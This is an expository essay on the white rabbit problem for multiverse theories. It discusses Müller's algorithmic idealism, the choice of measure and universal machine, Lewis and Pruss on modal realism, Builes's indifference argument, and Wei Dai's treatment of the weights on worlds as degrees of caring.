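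Suppose there are only three candidates for my next moment. The first, with weight 900, is a bacterium's. The second, with weight 99, is mine in a world that stays lawful. The third, with weight 1, is mine with a white rabbit in view. If I apply absolute sampling to the next moment, I have a 90 percent chance of becoming a bacterium. Relative sampling excludes the bacterium's moment because that moment doesn't continue my memories. I then have a 99 percent chance of a lawful moment and a 1 percent chance of seeing a rabbit.

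Relative sampling doesn't itself make the rabbit unlikely, however. The rabbit is rare in this example only because I gave it a low weight. With a thousand different rabbit moments of weight 99 each, relative sampling would predict a rabbit almost every time. According to Marchal, Saibal Mitra defended absolute sampling and Jesse Mazer defended relative sampling, while Wei Dai had gone back and forth between them. Both versions still need a rule for assigning the weights.

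### Müller's law for the next observation

The physicist Markus Müller combines relative sampling with the universal prior. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, represents an observer's state by a finite string of bits, x, which contains the observer's memories and current observations, conscious or not. At each step the string gains one bit. The chance that the next bit is b is

P(b | x) = M(xb) / [M(x0) + M(x1)],

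where M is the universal prior. Müller treats this as the fundamental law, and neither an external world nor the laws of physics enter into it. The chances are not beliefs, either. An insect walking towards the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is incapable of believing anything.

The value of M depends on the choice of universal machine, which was also the weak point in the earlier argument about exceptions. Müller lets us choose any machine, as long as we keep to it, and counts as predictions only the results that are the same for every machine. The predictions therefore don't depend on an arbitrary choice, but they are limited to the long run. The chance of any particular next bit can be almost anything between zero and one, depending on the machine, so the theory gives no definite probability that a cow will explode tomorrow.

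Müller proves two theorems about the long run. The first concerns any regularity that a computer can check and that can always continue. As such a regularity keeps holding without exception, its chance of failing at the next step approaches zero, and these chances add up to a finite total over all future steps. The total tends to be smaller for simpler regularities. Müller compares the rule "the last bit is 1" with the rule "the last bit is 1 until step N, and 0 after that". Both rules hold without exception up to step N, and the second is a simple example of a white rabbit. If N takes many bits to specify, the second rule is more complex, so Müller expects the first to be more likely to hold after step N.

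The second theorem is about whole systems of laws. Let μ be any computable rule that assigns probabilities to observations, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of its shortest program. With probability at least 2^-K(μ), the observer's chances will converge on those given by μ. The proof takes two steps:

1. M gives every string at least 2^-K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it.
2. By Solomonoff's theorem, M's predictions converge on μ's for a set of sequences that has probability 1 under μ. By step 1, that set has probability at least 2^-K(μ) under Müller's law.

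Once the chances have converged, the observer can predict what comes next by imagining the process that computes μ. Müller identifies this process with what we call the external world. It starts from a short program in a simple state, which he compares to the big bang, and it uses random bits as it runs.

K(μ) already includes the bits needed to locate the observer. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller 2024) points out in a footnote that the program for μ has to specify both the world and "your place in it". A law with exceptions takes more bits to specify than the same law without them, so its guaranteed minimum is lower.

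But these minimums are tiny. If the laws of physics took the 160,000 bits of Hutter's naive program, the theorem would guarantee them a probability of only 2^-160,000. The true probability could be much higher, but the theorem doesn't show that it is. Müller also doesn't know whether the chances are certain to converge on some computable law. He conjectures that a weaker kind of lawfulness might always emerge.

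Leslie rejected the idea that all possible worlds exist because it would make induction untrustworthy. Müller stipulates that induction works, by making a universal method of induction the law that governs what happens next. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) notes that he postulates algorithmic probability directly. His theorems show that an observer governed by this law can come to experience an orderly world, but not that the law follows from the existence of every possible observer state. An opponent could postulate equal counting instead.

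### Forgetting

The formula also assumes that nobody forgets anything. Each new state contains all of the previous one plus one bit, so my next state cannot be that of Marchal's bacterium unless the bacterium has all my memories. Müller called these postulates deficient and wanted to replace them with a version that allows forgetting, but he had not found one because standard algorithmic probability only describes strings that grow.

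In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller sketches one possible version of his theory in which the observer visits every state infinitely often. The observer would live in one lawful world until some dramatic event erased most of the memories that tied them to it. They would then "fall out of the world" and eventually settle in another. Simple states would presumably come up more often than complex ones. The observer would be certain to become something like a bacterium eventually, though not within the next second.

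### Boltzmann brains and a pink rabbit

Müller's theory differs most from ordinary counting when there are many copies of an observer. Müller imagines a vast universe with one person, Bob, living on a planet, and 10^90 Boltzmann brains in exactly the same state as Bob. If we count copies, the odds are 10^90 to 1 that Bob's next experience will be chaotic. On Müller's view, Bob is the state itself and not any one of the copies, so the prediction depends only on which bits are likely to follow that state.

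The chaotic continuation is likely only if a short program produces Bob's state and then chaos. Müller considers two candidates. One searches the universe for any record that looks like an observer's growing memory. It is short but very unlikely to produce Bob's exact memories. The other searches for Bob's state in particular, so it must contain a complete description of that state, which makes it very long. A program that gives the laws of physics and directions to Bob on the planet avoids both problems. Müller concludes that Bob should expect ordinary life to continue however many Boltzmann brains there are, and that cosmologists cannot reject a theory because it produces too many of them. The argument relies on a claim about when one description outweighs the others, which Müller supports informally and calls a reasonable conjecture.

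*Algorithmic idealism* applies similar reasoning to a computer simulation of a lawful world. A woman named Charlie lives in the simulation, and the person running it places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. What Charlie is likely to experience next depends only on her own state, which adding the rabbit doesn't change. According to Müller, she will therefore probably continue to experience a world without the rabbit. The simulated woman who sees the rabbit is as conscious as Charlie was and has all her memories, but is a very unlikely continuation of her. Müller calls such a figure a probabilistic changeling.

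In this theory, some states therefore contain the experience of seeing a white rabbit, but the chance of moving into such a state is low. Oddly, the theory implies that what we see happen to other people may not be what they are likely to experience. Müller proves that the two agree in the long run if the other person survives indefinitely and never forgets. Nobody outside could check what Charlie experiences, because the figure on the screen would report seeing the rabbit whether or not Müller is right. Müller also argues that shutting down a closed simulation would leave its inhabitants' experience essentially unaffected, and notes the parallel with Egan's dust theory.

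*Law without law* argues that some simple law should emerge, but not that it should be the law of our universe. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) notes that Müller does not try to derive the known laws of motion, and finds it unclear whether his approach can lead to a full quantum formalism.

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external physical world, debated the theory with Müller in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026). They agreed beforehand that the debate would succeed if either McQueen conceded that new arguments answered an objection or Müller conceded that the theory needed new concepts or revisions. They report that they met this condition and that the objections led to further development of the theory. The model they set out at the start is still the one in which nobody forgets, and they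 describe it as preliminary.

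## Whether any weighting is the right one: Lewis, the choice of measure and updateless decision theory

Every answer so far that makes white rabbits rare relies on a measure that favours short descriptions. Paddy Leahy complained in 2005 that a suitably chosen measure can give any answer, and this was part of a larger objection. Tegmark refuses to privilege any one mathematical structure, and a measure is a mathematical object too, so by the same logic we should consider every possible measure. To get predictions from them all, we would need a measure on the measures, then another on those, and so on in an infinite regress.

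### Finney's reply

Leahy suspected that simplicity seems natural only to people in a simple universe. Hal Finney replied that mathematicians had devised the universal prior decades earlier as pure mathematics, and that it was only later used to explain our universe. That history isn't quite accurate, since Solomonoff wanted a theory of prediction from the start. The reply also doesn't stop the regress, because a measure can be mathematically natural without governing what observers see. Finney conceded that the argument was "far from iron-clad".

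Three days later they discussed why equal counting is no safer. In Leahy's example, x lies between 0 and 1 and y is its square. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, y is below one half about 71 percent of the time, but if y is equally likely to fall anywhere, it is below one half 50 percent of the time. Finney found a similar conflict among the whole numbers. As we count upwards, the share of even numbers approaches one half and the share of primes approaches zero. The universal prior gives different figures for both, and Finney could not say which method was correct. For observers scattered through an infinite space, Finney preferred limiting shares, because such a space has no natural starting point from which to describe a location.

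Finney did draw a prediction from the simplicity weighting, which suggests that we should find ourselves in a very simple universe if such universes contain observers. A universe whose laws take 100 bits outweighs one whose laws take 1,000 bits by a factor of 2^900. Even very simple laws might be enough to produce observers. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rules fit into a few sentences, yet the game can carry out computations and might even allow intelligence to evolve. Finney cited Stephen Wolfram's estimate that between one in 100 and one in 100,000 simple systems can maintain stable structures with interesting behaviour. He concluded that either our universe is much simpler than it looks, or these very simple universes cannot support living things.

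Nobody yet knows whether either is true. Under Hutter's accounting, the simple universe would also lose its advantage if its observers were so sparse that locating one took 900 bits more than locating one of us. Finney did not mention this possibility.

### The choice of machine

In April 2007 Tegmark sent Schmidhuber a draft of a new paper. Schmidhuber replied with eighteen comments, which he copied to the Everything list. He repeated his objection that infinitely many structures cannot all have the same probability above zero, because however small that probability is, enough structures will bring the total above one.

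Some structures must therefore weigh more than others, but we can't tell from this which ones. We could list all the structures in any order and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Whichever structure we put first, even one full of white rabbits, would get half the total. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, calls a draw weighted by simplicity "the accepted solution", but this solution doesn't follow from the impossibility of equal weights.

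Tegmark complained in his draft that weights based on program length depend on how one writes structures as strings of bits. Schmidhuber called this misleading, because changing the machine changes the weights only by a constant factor. Tegmark (2007) still describes the dependence as a major concern in *The Mathematical Universe*, the version accepted that September.

Both statements are correct, because the constant can be enormous. If translating one machine's programs for another takes 300 bits, the two machines' weights for the same world can differ by a factor of up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) gives a practical example. On some convoluted machine, a very short program produces the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room, because the designer built Bigfoot into the programming language. Unlimited evidence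 would eventually outweigh the choice of machine, but we have to decide now whether to open the door to that room.

More ordinary evidence doesn't help with an exception that lies in the future, such as Matolcsi's law under which the sun rises every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. Insisting on the simplest machine, to exclude machines with such exceptions built in, brings back Leahy's regress, because how simple a machine is depends on the language we use to describe it.

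### Tegmark's restriction to computable structures

In the same paper, Tegmark suggests that only computable structures exist. In such a structure, a program that is certain to halt can work out each relation between the elements. Each such structure has a finite description in bits, so there are only countably many of them, which means one could put them all in a numbered list. Each description of n bits can then have weight 2^-n. Without the restriction, most structures would have no finite description, and this rule would give them no weight.

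The restriction conflicts with nearly every successful theory in physics, because these theories use real numbers, most of which take infinitely many digits to write down. Tegmark replies that nobody has measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits, so continuous quantities may be approximations, as the smooth equations for a fluid approximate a collection of atoms. Assigning weights is also difficult, because no general procedure can determine whether two programs define the same structure, so we cannot always know whether we are counting one structure twice.

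The restriction to computable laws does not exclude white rabbits, because computable laws remain computable when a finite list of exceptions is added. Critics objected that some universes in Tegmark's ensemble would contain miracles, such as water turning into wine. Tegmark replied that it was far from obvious that miracles could be common in a structure regular enough for observers to evolve. But evolution requires order only in the past, so his reply does not rule out miracles in the future.

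### Lewis and Pruss

Lewis faced much the same objection to modal realism. Peter Forrest argued in 1982 that for each lawful way our world could continue, infinitely many lawless ones are equally real. Alexander Pruss's *Possible Worlds* (2001) reports that Lewis replied, in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), that for each lawless continuation there are infinitely many lawful ones.

The proportion of whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which we list them. In their usual order, every second number is even. If we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but only about a third of any long stretch is even. Unlike whole numbers, possible worlds have no usual order, so on Lewis's reply no definite proportion of them stay lawful.

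If that is right, Forrest cannot infer that disorder is probable, but nobody can infer that order is probable either. This is a smaller problem for Lewis than for Tegmark. As the book *The Multiverse* explains, Lewis argued that modal realism was on balance a better account of possible worlds than its rivals. Tegmark wants to predict what we will observe, and he needs proportions to do that.

Pruss answers Lewis by comparing the sizes of the infinities. If the laws are deterministic, there is exactly one lawful continuation and infinitely many lawless ones. If the laws allow chance, there may be infinitely many lawful continuations, but they form a set, and Cantor proved that for every set there is a larger one. Pruss imagines worlds in which the Earth and the Sun vanish tomorrow and a cloud of photons replaces them for a day. The number of photons can be any of a range of infinite sizes,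 and if the range is wide enough, there are more of these worlds than lawful continuations.

Such worlds are not in Tegmark's computable ensemble, which contains only countably many structures. A larger set also need not be more probable. Pruss accepts that counting members does not settle probability, whether the members are worlds or points on a ruler. The universal prior can even give one lawful history more weight than uncountably many lawless ones. Pruss would reply that anyone who favors order in this way has to justify it.

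Lewis also argued that his opponents accept that countless lawless worlds are possible, so if possibilities undermine induction, everyone has the problem. Pruss thinks the opponents can escape it because they believe that only one world is actual. Suppose someone gives you a complete description of a possible world up to today, and you see no reason to expect it to stay lawful. You then learn that it is the actual world. On most views this matters, because what has happened in the actual world is evidence about what will happen there. For Lewis, however, "actual" works like "here" and means the world we are in. Pruss argues that learning which person in a description is you cannot by itself give you new reasons to believe anything about the world described.

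This argument is also a problem for Tegmark and Schmidhuber, who also hold that our universe is one of many real ones. They can reply that the description did give a reason to expect order, because lawful continuations weigh more, but then they must defend the weights. Pruss does not claim to have justified induction. The argument shows only that someone who believes in a single actual world can reject a premise Lewis must accept.

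Ordinary chance raises a related difficulty. Pruss imagines a world whose only chance event is one toss of a coin that, under the world's laws, has a two-thirds chance of landing heads. On Lewis's view there are two real worlds, one for each result, and each contains a person with the same evidence. If those two people should treat their positions alike, the probability of heads is one half, which contradicts the laws. Giving the heads world a weight of two thirds and the tails world one third would remove the contradiction, but we would need a reason to give one of two equally real people twice the weight of the other.

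### Builes's argument from indifference

David Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), turns this demand for equal treatment into a precise argument against modal realism. Suppose two identical people are in two indistinguishable rooms. Each should surely be 50 percent confident of being in the first. Builes generalises this into a principle called Center Indifference: if you know everything about what exists except who you are and what time it is, you should be equally confident of being in each position that fits your evidence. For a modal realist, what exists includes every possible universe. The argument runs as follows.

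1. Let H be the whole history of a universe up to now, and L a deterministic law that H obeys. Only one possible universe has history H and obeys L throughout.
2. If all possible universes exist, uncountably many have history H. For every positive number r, for instance, there is one that ends r seconds from now.
3. Each of these universes contains someone with exactly your evidence.
4. You must give equal credence, or degree of belief, to being each of these people. Since there are infinitely many of them, that credence is zero.
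5. At most countably many of them live in the universe that obeys L. Countably many zeros add up to zero, so your credence in L must be zero.

A modal realist would have to give L zero credence even if scientists had confirmed it for trillions of years without an anomaly. Builes reports that Lewis tried to block this reasoning by separating our universe from the rest, so that the actual world does not contain all those mistaken people. But Builes thinks we should be indifferent among everyone who exists, wherever they are.

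The conclusion concerns only laws that hold throughout a universe's history. In the universes that end after r seconds, events can follow L until the end, and uncountably many of those universes last beyond tomorrow. A dart has no chance of hitting any exact point on a board but may well hit the left half. Similarly, a modal realist could give zero credence to each universe and still be confident that the sun will rise tomorrow, though indifference between individual positions neither requires that confidence nor rules it out.

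The argument also depends on applying the principle to infinitely many people. Builes offers a restricted version for readers who distrust it when the number is infinite, but that version covers only finite cases and so cannot support the argument. The full principle would still apply to Tegmark's computable structures, because there are infinitely many of them and equal credence in each would have to be zero.

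In a footnote, Builes grants that a modal realist could reject Center Indifference, but would then have to give up an intuitive verdict about the two rooms. Anyone who applies the universal prior to a real ensemble already has to reject Center Indifference, because that prior gives different weights to people in different universes.

*Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a 2026 draft by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, examines the drawbacks of giving less weight to people who are massively deceived. In one of its cases, a person whose senses are reliable lives on Monday and dies, and a fair coin then decides whether the person who lives on Tuesday is deceived (heads) or undeceived (tails). If a deceived person gets a tenth of the usual weight, and heads and tails are equally likely given that it is Monday, then heads has a total weight of 1.1 and tails has 2. Before taking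 any evidence into account, we would then have to give a fair coin only a 35 percent chance of heads.

The proposal was designed for Boltzmann brains and helps less with white rabbits. Dogramaci and colleagues start by assuming that whether someone is deceived at a given moment depends only on history up to then. On this assumption, a person in a world whose laws will fail tomorrow is not yet deceived today and keeps full weight. They also set aside infinite populations, so they do not answer Builes's case directly.

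### Weights as degrees of caring

Wei Dai proposed to stop looking for the correct weights. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers four things that the weights on possible worlds might express:

- beliefs about which single world is real
- beliefs about which of many real worlds we are in
- how real each world is
- how much we care about each world

Dai finds all four arbitrary. A prior should express complete ignorance, but even the universal prior depends on someone's choice of machine. Arbitrariness is less troubling if the weights express how much someone cares about each universe, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Dai leaned towards this interpretation, but admitted that it adds another hard problem about values to those we already have. Treating the weights as caring would end Leahy's regress, since there would be no true measure to find.

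The interpretation fits updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai had outlined in *Towards a New Decision Theory* earlier that year. An ordinary agent uses evidence to discard some worlds, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and then chooses an act. A UDT agent discards nothing. In the version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out, the agent compares policies, each of which specifies what to do after every possible observation. The value of a policy f is

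EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome E, covering the histories of all the worlds the agent cares about. M(f, E) is how likely the agent thinks E is if it adopts f, and U(E) is how much it values E. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and does whatever that policy prescribes for its actual observations. If the agent values events in each world independently of the others, U is a weighted sum over worlds, and the weights can express how much it cares about each. Dai recommended including every mathematical structure by default.

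Suppose a farmer can store food for the winter. In lawful worlds, whose total weight is w, this gains 10. In chaotic worlds, with the remaining weight, it changes nothing. Storing food is therefore better by

10 × w + 0 × (1 − w) = 10w,

which is positive for any w above zero. Even if w were only 8 in 10^31, the chance of 100 more lawful events under equal counting, the farmer should store the food. An ordinary agent who treated w as a probability would do the same. UDT adds the claim that nobody has to establish the true value of w.

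The result depends heavily on the assumption that the act changes nothing in chaotic worlds. But the farmer works today, before any laws fail, so the work takes effort in every world. If that effort counts as a loss of 1, storing food is better than not storing it by 10w − 1, so the farmer should store food only if w is above one tenth.

Particular acts might also bring rewards in chaotic worlds. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* imagined a world where people's preferences are satisfied according to how much of their skin they cover in red body paint. If such worlds have weight k and painting gains 10 in them, a farmer with time for only one task should choose the paint whenever k is greater than w. Red paint may do harm in other worlds, but whether this exactly cancels the benefit depends on the weights. A farmer who cares more about simpler worlds can ignore the paint, because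 the special rule makes a world's description longer. But this relies on the same preference for short descriptions as before, now as a value the farmer happens to hold.

The same commenter asked why anyone should hold this view. If no fact settles which worlds matter, we could care only about those in which everything turns out as we wish. Dai asked in reply whether someone convinced that all worlds are real would spend all their money on lottery tickets. If not, he argued, that person already cares more about simple worlds. But people might also avoid lottery tickets because they believe they will probably lose, so their behaviour does not show that the weights are values.

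How much someone cares about a universe can also differ from how probable it is. A contributor to a 2014 discussion, *I like simplicity but not that much*, might care more about complex universes than a probability measure would suggest. If the weights measure caring and halve with each extra bit, a person whose world has laws 30 bits longer than ours matters about a billionth as much as one of us. It is odd to value people this way, though the same ratio would be unremarkable as a statement about how probable their world is.

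Caring about lawful worlds also does not explain why we observe order. If two people live in the same lawful world, and one cares only about lawful worlds while the other cares only about chaotic ones, both still see the sun rise, because their values have no effect on it. The second person may, however, have made worse preparations.

Matolcsi would reduce even expectation to a kind of bet, in which anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences and being surprised means meeting a situation one hadn't planned for. A defender of UDT could add that order is "unlikely" only relative to some measure, so without a correct measure there is no improbable fact to explain. This removes the white rabbit objection, but it also leaves the ensemble theory without predictions. If no share of observers is the right one to expect, our orderly record cannot count for or against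 Tegmark's theory.
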